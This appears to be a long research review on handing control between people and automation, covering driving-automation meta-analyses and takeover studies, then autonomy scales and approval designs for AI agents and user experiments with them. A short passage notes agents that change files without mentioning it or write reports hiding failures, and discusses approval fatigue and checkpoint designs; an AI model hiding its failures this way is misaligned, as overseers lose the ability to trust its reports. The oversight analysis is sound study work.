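Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, that compared Level 2 with manual driving and had 1,482 participants in total. The table shows the differences in standard deviations, and a positive number means the measure was higher with the automation on.

| Measure | Independent samples | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
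| Workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road | 17 | +0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Non-driving activities, such as texting | 10 | +0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |

Drivers looked away more, although their workload was about the same. The glance result is the best supported of the three. It did not differ significantly between road and simulator studies, and there was no sign that journals had published only the striking results. It does not show whether individual glances were long enough to be dangerous.

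The result for non-driving activities is weaker. The difference was 0.76 in simulators but only 0.11 on roads, where the interval includes zero. Neither number is a good guide to what people do when alone, because only three samples came from simulators, and many drivers on the road had a researcher in the car or were not free to use their phones.

### Why single studies disagreed about workload

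Individual studies have found that Level 2 raised workload, lowered it or left it unchanged, partly because they measured it differently. Drivers tended to rate their workload lower with automation (−0.23, not significant), while bodily signals such as heart rate showed almost no difference (+0.03). Behavioural tests suggested slightly higher workload (+0.13, significant). Most of these tests timed drivers' responses to a signal that came every few seconds. Bored or drowsy drivers also respond slowly, so slower responses could instead mean that drivers had too little to do.

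Chance explains much of the remaining variation between studies. Many had fewer than forty participants, and the results from behavioural tests and bodily signals varied no more than sampling error would produce. Only drivers' ratings of their workload varied more, and Vasta and Biondi traced some of this variation to whether drivers had a second task. Drivers who had one both with and without automation rated their workload 0.58 standard deviations lower with automation, compared with a difference of only 0.06 when there was no second task.

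Results also varied with drivers' experience of partial automation. In one study, only drivers already familiar with such systems rated their workload lower with the automation on. In two others, only experienced drivers took on more non-driving activities. Valid studies of newcomers and owners can therefore produce different results.

### The earlier picture, from 2014

An older meta-analysis, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found a much larger drop in workload. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. "Highly automated" here means any system that controlled both speed and steering, including systems that would now count as Level 2. Vasta and Biondi's analysis includes at least two of the same experiments as Level 2.

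| Measure | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100), 32 studies | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a screen in the car, 12 studies | 100% | 112% | 261% |

The published values for each study suggest that the drop was so large because some people had a second task. Fifteen studies compared manual with highly automated driving. In six of them, all by Young and Stanton, people also had to compare figures on a screen, and their average workload fell from 61 to 15. In the other nine, it fell from 38 to 28. Other differences between the laboratories may have contributed, but the pattern agrees with Vasta and Biondi's finding about second tasks. Automation greatly reduces workload for someone doing a second task, which a Level 2 driver is not supposed to do.

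Drivers became more or less aware of their surroundings depending on what they did with their spare attention. Twelve people told to look for objects while travelling in a military convoy spotted 47 per cent of them with automation and 39 per cent when driving by hand. In a simulator where drivers could entertain themselves, they watched the road 53 per cent of the time with automation and 72 per cent without. They used a DVD player for about a third of the automated drive and almost never while driving manually.

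### How long people take to take over

A Level 3 car must request a takeover early enough for the driver to respond, but the SAE standard does not specify how many seconds that requires. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the question. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In a collection of 520 cases from earlier research, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 76 metres.

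Some drivers take much longer than average to take over, so a request timed for the average driver comes too late for them. But drivers may treat very early requests as false alarms. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. This would be difficult, since they list 23 factors that affect the time, including age, traffic and what the driver was doing. *Highly automated driving*, a study of Level 3 takeovers, reports that working memory was the main predictor of whether a driver avoided a collision.

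In a simulator experiment included in de Winter and colleagues' review, Radlmayr, Gold and Bengler compared taking over from automated driving with driving manually in 48 people. They distracted the drivers with a visual or mental task, and the car gave a warning tone. People took 2.37 seconds to respond after automated driving and 1.85 seconds when driving manually. Seven collided after automated driving and five when driving manually, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

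The delay is larger without a warning. In another experiment in the review, the car ahead braked hard at the moment the automatic speed control failed. With automation, the eighteen drivers braked 1.60 seconds after first looking at the hazard, compared with 0.85 seconds without it. Because the timing began with that first look, looking elsewhere cannot explain the difference. Perhaps they waited to see whether the car would brake by itself.

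UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* reports a simulator experiment in which 72 people used a Level 3 system. The probability of a collision was 6 per cent with a timely warning and up to 52 per cent without one. Drivers may look away from the road in a Level 3 car because the system is supposed to warn them when they need to take over. A system that fails silently does not meet that requirement, so the higher figure shows the risk when people treat a car as Level 3 and it is not.

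Real cars sometimes give little warning before the driver must take over. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left their lane. This does not break the rules at Level 2, because the driver is supposed to watch the road at all times, but a driver who relies on the request will almost certainly react too late.

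The car may also hand back only part of the driving. In a sharp bend, automatic steering can switch off while speed control stays on, so the driver has to know which part to take over. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023, *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*) tested an interface that used sound, vibration and a display of how close the system was to its limits. Forty people took part in simulator sessions over three weeks. The interface improved their knowledge of the automation, but this did not necessarily improve their driving.

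### Takeovers on real roads

Simulator experiments usually start timing a takeover at a warning, but Level 2 drivers often take over without one. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded unclear cases and those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, leaving 6,206. In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

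Wang and Zhou measured danger by time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives three seconds. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time-to-collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

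This does not show that automation made drivers slow to react, because the gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, and the study had no matching set of emergencies in manual driving. Wang and Zhou also modelled how drivers brake after a takeover and applied the model to the seconds before it. Drivers were more likely to step in when the vehicle ahead was looming up faster than the model predicted a human driver would allow. This suggests that many were watching and had a sense of what the car should be doing. But the data include only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who should have stepped in and didn't. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers who use openpilot, an add-on driving system, and who may know more about automation than most drivers.

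### What changes with experience

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have followed new users for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes ten people who drove a Volvo that could steer and control its speed. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement from driving as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

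Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with three new groups, 29 people in all, in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The increase in distraction over time did not appear in every group. One group was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time with the system on, about as much in the first two weeks as in the last two, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Reagan concluded that the technology was associated with more distraction in all three groups. Distraction may therefore grow with experience or be high from the beginning, and groups of about ten are too small to show which is more common.

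Safeguards also change behavior, though not always as designers intend. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed fourteen people who had never used partial automation through a month with a Tesla. The car reminds inattentive drivers to watch the road, then gives stronger warnings, and finally slows down and locks them out of the system. In just over 12,000 miles with the system on, the drivers set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They learned the sequence of warnings, and a driver who knows when the next one is due can respond just in time to prevent it without paying much attention to the road.

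In a study lasting six to eight weeks, the AAA Foundation (2023) reported that drivers may at first pay more attention to the road with partial automation than without it. After six weeks of practice, their attention to driving had fallen significantly when the automation was on, at least on simpler roads. Many of the studies that Vasta and Biondi pooled observed people for no more than two or three hours, so they may underestimate how much regular users disengage.

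Drivers learn when they need to watch, so watching less is not necessarily complacency. De Winter and colleagues cite a survey in which people who had owned adaptive cruise control for longer were more aware of its limits. They also describe a simulator experiment in which drivers took over when the automation was likely to reach its limits and left it alone when it was likely to handle the situation. To judge whether experienced drivers watch too little, researchers would need to know how often the system fails in ways they do not expect.

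### Does driving show the same trade-off?

The pooled laboratory experiments suggested that more automation improves routine performance but worsens recovery from failures. Driving studies support the claim about recovery fairly well, at least when the automation fails without warning. De Winter and colleagues found many experiments in which drivers using automation reacted later or crashed more often than manual drivers, and several that showed no difference. Almost all drivers who had a timely warning avoided a collision.

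Whether recovery gets worse with each increase in automation is less clear. In one simulator experiment, a car ahead braked hard and the automation failed without warning. Drivers would have hit the car in 43 per cent of cases when the automation had been steering as well as controlling speed, and in 22 per cent when it had controlled only speed. In another experiment, nearly the same number of people responded to a failure of the fuller automation (25 of 44) as to a failure of speed control alone (27 of 44).

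Neither driving meta-analysis measured how well the car and driver performed together while the automation worked. The benefit they measured during normal operation was spare attention, which drivers can use to look for hazards or to watch a film. A full evaluation would compare the crashes that automation prevents in ordinary driving with those that follow failed takeovers.

### Slower tasks

Most of these takeovers are over within seconds, which limits how far the results apply to other work. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters, such as the bend, the lane and the car ahead. A doctor who takes over a patient after a night of automatic treatment also has to find out which drugs the pump gave, and why. Bainbridge's control-room operators came in a quarter of an hour or more before taking over, which is longer than even the slowest drivers in these experiments took.

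Drivers who take over from automation also use a skill they have practised for years, so the experiments in the 2014 driving meta-analysis cannot show how people cope if they never learned to do the job themselves. The experiments lasted three hours at most and, like the laboratory experiments, were too short to test for loss of skill.

Driving experiments may exaggerate the difficulty of taking over a slower task, because a driver has no time to ask a colleague or read a log. But it is obvious almost at once when a car leaves its lane, whereas a wrong dose or a mistake in a calculation can go unnoticed for days. The simulator experiment in *When there is no rush to take over* is a little closer to slower work. Its 32 participants prepared to leave a motorway at a planned exit and could regain awareness at their own pace, but they knew that they would have to take over, and roughly when.

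## Scales of autonomy for AI agents

AI agents mostly do slower work than driving, such as writing software or researching a report. Researchers have proposed several scales for how much of this work an agent may do alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces such scales back to the ten-level scale of 1978 and adopts a five-level one.

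### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user. It sets out five levels, each named after the role the user still has.

| User's role | Who plans | Who acts | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | User, with the agent doing subtasks | The agent does nothing unless the user calls on it or approves |
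| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | The user can edit the plan and the agent's work, and take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, with comments from the user | Agent | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent | The user approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | The user can read a log and switch the agent off |

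Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An operator decides what to look for and asks the agent for summaries along the way. A collaborator might give the agent the reading and do the data analysis themselves. The agent would ask a consultant what the report should look like, but would choose a bulleted format itself and ask an approver to confirm it. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at the operator level, Google's Gemini Deep Research at the consultant level and the coding agent Devin at the approver level.

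### Autonomy as a design choice

The agent in this example has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels. Feng and colleagues use the example to argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do sums has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. In practice, agency depends on the agent's tools, so the program that does sums has high autonomy but low agency.

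The separation is useful but incomplete. An agent at the approver level has to recognise which actions are consequential, unless someone has listed them in advance, and recognising them is a capability. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can do this reliably.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues developed a related scheme at the oil company ExxonMobil, described in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). They rate what an agent can do and what it may do on separate five-level scales, and an agent's capability limits how much permission it can get. A simple program could therefore never get a high level of permission, however harmless its job. They also write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a narrow scope, which seems to conflict with that limit.

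If developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy, they can also commit to it. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A government agency, non-profit or company would issue them. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at a particular level and no higher, and the issuer would run its own tests. The certificate would need renewing if the agent was given a new tool or environment. Other developers could then tell how an agent will behave before connecting it to their own. For example, a group made up only of operator-level agents would do nothing until it received instructions.

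The proposed test first gives the agent a set of tasks with no help. If it succeeds often enough, it counts as level 5. If not, a person gives approvals, then advice, and so on, until it succeeds often enough, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. The test therefore partly measures capability. An agent that never asks for anything and gets half its tasks wrong has the highest possible autonomy by definition, but it fails the test for level 5. An issuer relying on this test could understate the autonomy of an agent that badly needs a limit.

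A certificate alone would also give little information about risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

### A scale adapted from cars

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead adapts the levels of driving automation. At level 0, the system acts only as a person dictates. It takes on one task at level 1, a range of tasks at level 2, most tasks with human input on critical points at level 3, and all tasks in certain circumstances at level 4. At level 5, it does every task without oversight.

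"Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance" supplements a scale of autonomy with separate scales for an agent's impact on the world, the complexity of its goals and the range of its abilities, so each agent has a profile. The impact score depends on both where the agent operates and how much it can change there. A program that recommends trades would therefore get a different score from one that makes them.

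The five roles have no such score. If an agent works alone, its user is an observer whether it summarises new laws or makes payments. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) add five levels of agency, from reasoning about text that the user supplies to making changes that are hard to undo. They stress that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorised it. For example, a payment to the wrong account is just as hard to recover if a person approved it.

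Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale mixes the number of tasks an agent does with the amount of oversight it gets, so a program that does one task with nobody watching fits level 1 by its number of tasks and level 5 by its oversight. The scale also doesn't specify whether the person can edit the plan, veto an action or only switch the system off. Their impact score distinguishes simulated settings, settings where the agent acts through people, and physical settings, but an agent that deletes a company's live data fits none of these neatly.

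Other researchers define "autonomy" differently. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as the most complex work at which an agent succeeds often enough, which is a measure of skill. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls. Its top level is an agent that writes and runs new code, and the scale has no separate level for agents that need a person to approve each run.

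### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to replace an old payment library. The agent drafts a plan, shows it and starts work. It edits 40 files without asking and lists the changes at the end, but it asks before deleting three others. The table places each action on the 1978 scale, the four-stage profile (a score of 0 to 3 each for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out) and the scale of user roles.

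| Action | 1978 level | Four-stage profile | User's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting the plan | 6: informs the user in time to stop it | 3, 3, 3, 0 | Approver |
| Editing files | 7: acts and always reports afterwards | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Approver |
| Deleting files | 5: acts if the user approves | 3, 3, 2, 3 | Approver |

Deleting is clearly less automated than editing on the 1978 scale. Their profiles are almost the same, because the approval lowers only one entry by one point. The user is an "approver" in both cases, because that label describes a whole arrangement in which the agent does routine things alone and asks about the rest. This makes "approver" the best single label of the three, but it doesn't specify which actions need approval.

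Small changes to the agent also change the programmer's role. If the agent waited for comments on its plan, the programmer would be a consultant. If the programmer could open the files and take over halfway, that would fit the collaborator role, even if they never did. If the agent made the plan but asked before every edit, the planning would fit the approver role, but the controls would fit the operator role.

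The trouble with using one number shows up when the permissions are reversed. Imagine a second agent that asks before editing but deletes freely.

| Agent | Level for 40 edits | Level for 3 deletions | Average level per action | Actions needing approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before deleting | 7 | 5 | 6.9 | 7% |
| Asks before editing | 5 | 7 | 5.1 | 93% |

If the programmer keeps earlier versions of the edited files but has no copy of the deleted ones, the second agent is more dangerous, even though its average level is lower. Levels are ranks, so averaging them is not valid anyway. The highest and lowest levels do not distinguish the agents either, because they are 7 and 5 for both. A description has to list permissions by action to show the difference.

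*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five roles to 30 widely used agents, using public information up to the end of 2025. Most covered a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ran from level 2 to level 4. HubSpot's agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a business was designing them and at level 5 once events such as a database change could start them automatically. Whether an agent asked for approval often depended on the action. Three command-line agents asked before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

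Some designers set permissions by action from the start. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for managing mines in which an agent can suggest an action, act with approval or act alone, depending on the kind of situation. Irreversible and safety-critical actions always go to a human dispatcher.

Even a list of permissions can leave gaps, because different actions can have the same effect. A coding agent that must ask before deleting a file could still edit the file until it was empty. Basing permissions on an action's consequences would close this gap, but a person or program would first have to work out those consequences.

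### What "continuous" autonomy could mean

The levels and roles only rank agents, as degree of automation does. Three other measures come closer to treating autonomy the way people sometimes describe it, as a continuous quantity that a developer can turn up or down.

Time without intervention is a true quantity, because 40 minutes is twice as long as 20, but it is a poor measure of authority. A faster model does the same work in less time, and the coding agent would run longer with the same permissions on a job with nothing to delete. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses run times, and the trend depends on the statistic. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the longest runs of the company's coding agent nearly doubled within months while the typical run barely changed.

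The share of actions that need approval is also a true quantity, once someone has defined an action. Defining one is difficult because a single typed command can delete a thousand files. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly defines low autonomy as pausing for approval at frequent checkpoints. But a share counts every action equally, so an agent that needs approval for 93 per cent of its actions looks almost fully supervised even if it can delete files freely. The share is also easy to confuse with the share of requests that the user grants. A user who grants every request may have stopped reading them, and has not necessarily given the agent any more authority.

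A threshold of risk comes closest to what most users care about. The agent estimates how much harm an action might do and asks the user first if the estimate is above the threshold. Suppose a deletion has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and a wrong deletion would lose 300 minutes of work. The expected loss is 6 minutes. If an edit has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and a wrong edit would lose 4 minutes, the expected loss is 0.2 minutes. With a threshold of 1 minute, the agent asks before the deletion but makes the edit without asking.

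The threshold is a true quantity here because harm is measured in minutes. It would be only a ranking if the developer labeled actions as low, medium or high risk. Even when harm is measured in minutes, autonomy does not rise in proportion to the threshold. In this example, raising the threshold from 1 to 5 minutes changes nothing, while raising it from 5 to 7 lets the agent delete files by itself. The threshold is also only as reliable as the estimates of harm, which may come from the same model that is about to make the mistake.

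### Does the older evidence carry over?

The automation in each of the earlier experiments did one job, such as resolving conflicts between aircraft, diagnosing faults or keeping a car in its lane, and experimenters knew the right answer. Agents take on open-ended work, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that text and code often have no single correct version to check against. An experimenter can tell students that an aid is 80 per cent reliable, but an agent's reliability varies with the kind of request, so it is less clear what level of reliability calibrated trust should match. Bainbridge's operators faced a similar problem when they could judge only whether a computer's results looked acceptable. Her argument probably applies to agents better than any particular number from the laboratory does.

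Agents also work in long chains, where each action builds on the ones before. If every step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected, a 30-step task comes out entirely right 74 per cent of the time. Making each step ten times more reliable doesn't raise this rate if tasks also become ten times longer, since 300 steps at 99.9 per cent again give 74 per cent. Checking earlier reduces rework. If step 4 is wrong, the agent has to redo seven steps if the user finds out after step 10, but 27 if the user finds out at the end.

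Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested this with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. In one condition, people checked the work only at the end. In the other, the agent also stopped for checks at intermediate points, selected using a model to keep the expected total time short. The extra checks cut the average time by 13.5 per cent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Supervision can therefore save time even during routine work, which the lumberjack trade-off does not suggest. The study compared these checks only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that the chosen points work better than other intermediate ones.

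More frequent approvals mean more mental work, because to judge each step an approver has to remember the goal, the plan and what the agent has already done. Mitchell and colleagues argue that scales based on the user's role leave out this work. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Their position paper draws partly on developers' own accounts, so it is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

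Many agent failures also give no signal. An agent may change a file without mentioning it or write a report that hides a failure, whereas an alarm eventually sounded when students in the air traffic simulator missed a conflict. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) proposes a scale that reserves level 3 for agents that can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents in its study at level 2. They sent email, ran commands and managed files, but did not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

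Driving experiments in which the car failed silently are a better guide to such agents than those in which it gave a timely warning. Designers can rely less on the agent's judgement by adding checkpoints. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step, from escalation, where the agent stops when it is unsure. A checkpoint still works when the agent is confidently wrong, but only at steps where someone expected trouble.

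When users find a mistake, they can often pause an AI agent and restore an earlier version of a file, which gives agents an advantage over cars and power plants. Fast recovery is of little use when an action cannot be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong person, so checking beforehand matters more for these actions.

The user may also be unable to take over the work. Unlike the students and drivers in the earlier experiments, someone who has an agent write a program in a language they have never learned cannot do the task manually. An experiment with such users would have to measure something other than manual performance, such as whether they notice that the program is wrong and can get it fixed, perhaps by a colleague or another agent.

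## Experiments on trust in assistants that ask before acting

An agent with a risk threshold asks its user before taking actions above that threshold and does the rest alone. Researchers have begun to use working AI agents to test whether people trust such an agent more and whether they catch more of its mistakes. These are separate questions, because people can trust an agent more without catching more of its mistakes.

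### Asking only when private information is at stake

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 450 people in the United States an agent that took part in a group chat on their behalf. The chat was either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion with two relatives about a family trip. Participants used a working agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, instead of judging a described scenario. But the colleagues and relatives were AI characters with mostly fixed scripts, so no real person learned anyone's private information.

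Before the chat, participants described their work or travel plans and listed three real facts they would not want the others to know, such as a doctor's appointment or a credit card debt. The agent then wrote five messages in their name. One version sent each message only after the participant had approved or edited it. Another sent every message by itself while the participant watched. The third version used risk-contingent confirmation. It sent messages by itself, but if a separate AI model detected sensitive information in one, the agent held that message back and asked the participant.

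The experimenters also varied personalisation, or how much the agent knew about its user. Three versions of the agent and three types of personalisation made nine groups of 50 people. The table shows how far ratings differed from those of people who approved every message. Both scales run from 1 to 7. The figures in the lower two rows are sums of the published coefficients.

| What the agent knew | Privacy concern, risk-contingent | Privacy concern, acts alone | Trust, risk-contingent | Trust, acts alone |
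|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the private facts | −0.79 | −0.23 | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| Only the facts that were not private | −0.06 | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Nothing | +1.03 | +0.63 | −0.10 | −0.32 |

When the agent had access to people's secrets, having it ask for confirmation only in risky cases significantly reduced concern and raised trust by about half a point. Trust and concern did not differ significantly between people who approved every message and people who could only watch.

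Zhang and colleagues emphasise that risk-contingent confirmation made personalisation less off-putting. Among people who approved every message, concern was 2.07 points higher if the agent knew everything than if it knew nothing. With risk-contingent confirmation, the gap was only 0.24 points. But more than half of this narrowing comes from the condition where the agent knew nothing (bottom row of the table). Even there, people with risk-contingent confirmation were about a point more concerned than those who approved every message.

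A likely reason is that the agent never asked these participants anything. The detector raised only three false alarms in the experiment, none of them in the risk-contingent groups whose agent lacked the private facts. (The paper also reports that everyone with a risk-contingent agent received at least one request, which is hard to reconcile with this count.) The experimenters had told these participants that the agent would ask about sensitive messages, but it sent all five messages without asking, so they couldn't tell whether it was checking carefully or not checking at all.

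### Perceived control

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain in trust by perceived control, which here means how far people believe that they control who gets their personal information and how the agent uses it. Participants rated four statements about this from 1 to 5. Among people whose agent knew their secrets, perceived control was 0.48 points higher with risk-contingent confirmation than with approval of every message (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Each extra point of perceived control went with 0.48 points less concern and 0.42 points more trust. Multiplying the two steps gives the part of each effect that runs through perceived control:

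change in concern = 0.48 × (−0.48) ≈ −0.23

change in trust = 0.48 × 0.42 ≈ +0.20

Surprisingly, people felt more in control when they approved fewer messages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them, though five messages gave them little time to tire. Alternatively, people may see approval requests as protection when they appear only for leaks, but as routine when they appear for every message.

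In general, people did not feel more in control when the agent asked less often. The share who felt in control was highest, at 86 per cent, in the two groups who approved every message and whose agent did not have their secrets. It was lowest, at 42 per cent, when the agent had all their information and acted alone.

The evidence that perceived control causes trust is also limited. People rated both in the same survey after the chat, so those who liked the agent may have given it high ratings on both. When Zhang and colleagues left out everyone affected by a detector error, risk-contingent confirmation still reduced concern by 0.26 points through perceived control, but it reduced concern by another 1.19 points in ways that none of their measures captured, so perceived control probably explains part of the effect but not most of it.

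### Noticing a leak and stopping it

Every agent that had access to its user's secrets included at least one of them in a message. After the chat, the experimenters asked participants whether the messages had contained any sensitive information. For the groups with these agents, the correct answer was always yes.

| | Approved every message | Risk-contingent | Acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed sensitive information | 31 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
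| Noticed it and removed at least one item | 30 of 50 | 28 of 50 | Not possible |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that risk-contingent confirmation helps people identify leaks, but a difference of three people is too small to support this. Compared with approving every message, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 percentage points worse to 25 points better. Slightly fewer people with the risk-contingent agent removed anything. Trust therefore rose without a clear improvement in people's ability to identify leaks.

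Risk-contingent confirmation also depends on the detector, which flagged 316 of the 377 messages that contained a private fact. When the detector missed one, a person who approved every message could still catch the leak, but the risk-contingent agent sent the message immediately. This happened to 21 of its 50 users. Across all three versions, people who had experienced a missed leak rated their trust 0.58 points lower than those for whom the detector flagged every leak, so trust partly followed performance.

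A more sensitive detector may interrupt users more often. When Zhang and colleagues ran other models on the same messages, GPT-5.5 missed only 7 leaks but flagged 106 harmless messages, while Claude Opus 4.8 missed 19 and flagged 27. If a detector raises enough false alarms, using a risk-contingent agent becomes much like having to approve every action.

### Editing the plan or approving the steps

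A designer also has to choose when in a task to involve the user. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared involving users in planning with involving them in execution. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, but its tools were simulated, so no money moved.

The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into an action. About half of the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, while the others had to accept it. In each group, some participants reviewed the actions one by one and could approve, comment on or replace each one. For the rest, the agent carried out the plan automatically.

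Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted the execution. He and colleagues counted trust in the plan as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan that experts had given full marks or distrusted one that they had not. For trust in the execution, they used the correctness of the result instead of the experts' marks.

| | Fully automatic | Approved actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
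|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibrated trust in the execution | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The middle row leaves out tasks in which editing had made the plan worse. He and colleagues had predicted that each kind of involvement would improve both calibration and performance, but the results supported none of these four predictions. Involvement also had no significant effect on scores from a separate trust questionnaire.

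The average rates of correct results combine opposite effects from different tasks. In the alarm task, the agent's plan was right, and letting people edit it reduced success from 95 to 75 per cent when execution was automatic. In the task of booking a trip to Japan, the plan was good but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not fit the request. Having people approve the agent's actions raised success from 6 to 23 per cent among those who could not edit the plan, but most people still approved the wrong itinerary.

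Involvement also had drawbacks. People who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those who went through the actions reported more effort. Participants with the fully automatic agent were the most confident, although their success rate was about average.

### Why a plausible plan misleads

Three of the six plans had a flaw. Among people who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed one. Someone who trusted all six would have been right half the time, and every group scored almost exactly that.

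The currency task shows how a plan can look right and fail. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps:

1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions, with "buy euros" and "sell US dollars" as sub-steps.

This plan includes both of the requested transactions, with the right currencies and amounts. However, the agent turns each main step into a single action, and step 2 combined the two transactions, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, but to find the error, participants had to remember it and work out what the agent would do. The fix was to split step 2 into two steps.

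Approving the actions did not help, because the login and the purchase were both correct. The mistake was a missing action, and people could no longer add a step once they were approving actions. None of the 64 people who could approve actions but not edit the plan completed both transactions. Among those who could edit it, between 10 and 13 per cent succeeded.

He et al. think clear, logical layouts led people to trust flawed plans. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". This explanation is reasonable but untested, because the experiment did not compare tidy plans with untidy ones.

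Their scoring may also make people look worse at judging plans than they were. People were asked about the outcome, but their answers were scored against the experts' rating of the plan. With the fully automatic agent, a flawed plan for paying a credit card bill led to a correct result 78 per cent of the time, yet anyone who trusted it counted as miscalibrated. Anyone who trusted the plan for the Japan trip counted as calibrated because the plan had full marks, even though it led to a correct result only 6 per cent of the time.

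Current models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, so these success rates are out of date, but there is less reason to think people have become better at finding a flaw in a plan that looks complete.

### Wanting to be asked

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied an agent that did not ask before acting. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send email, for five tasks with invented files and a test email account. Everyone used the same version, so the study can show when students wanted the agent to ask, but not what asking would have changed. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

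| Task, in the order students did them | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

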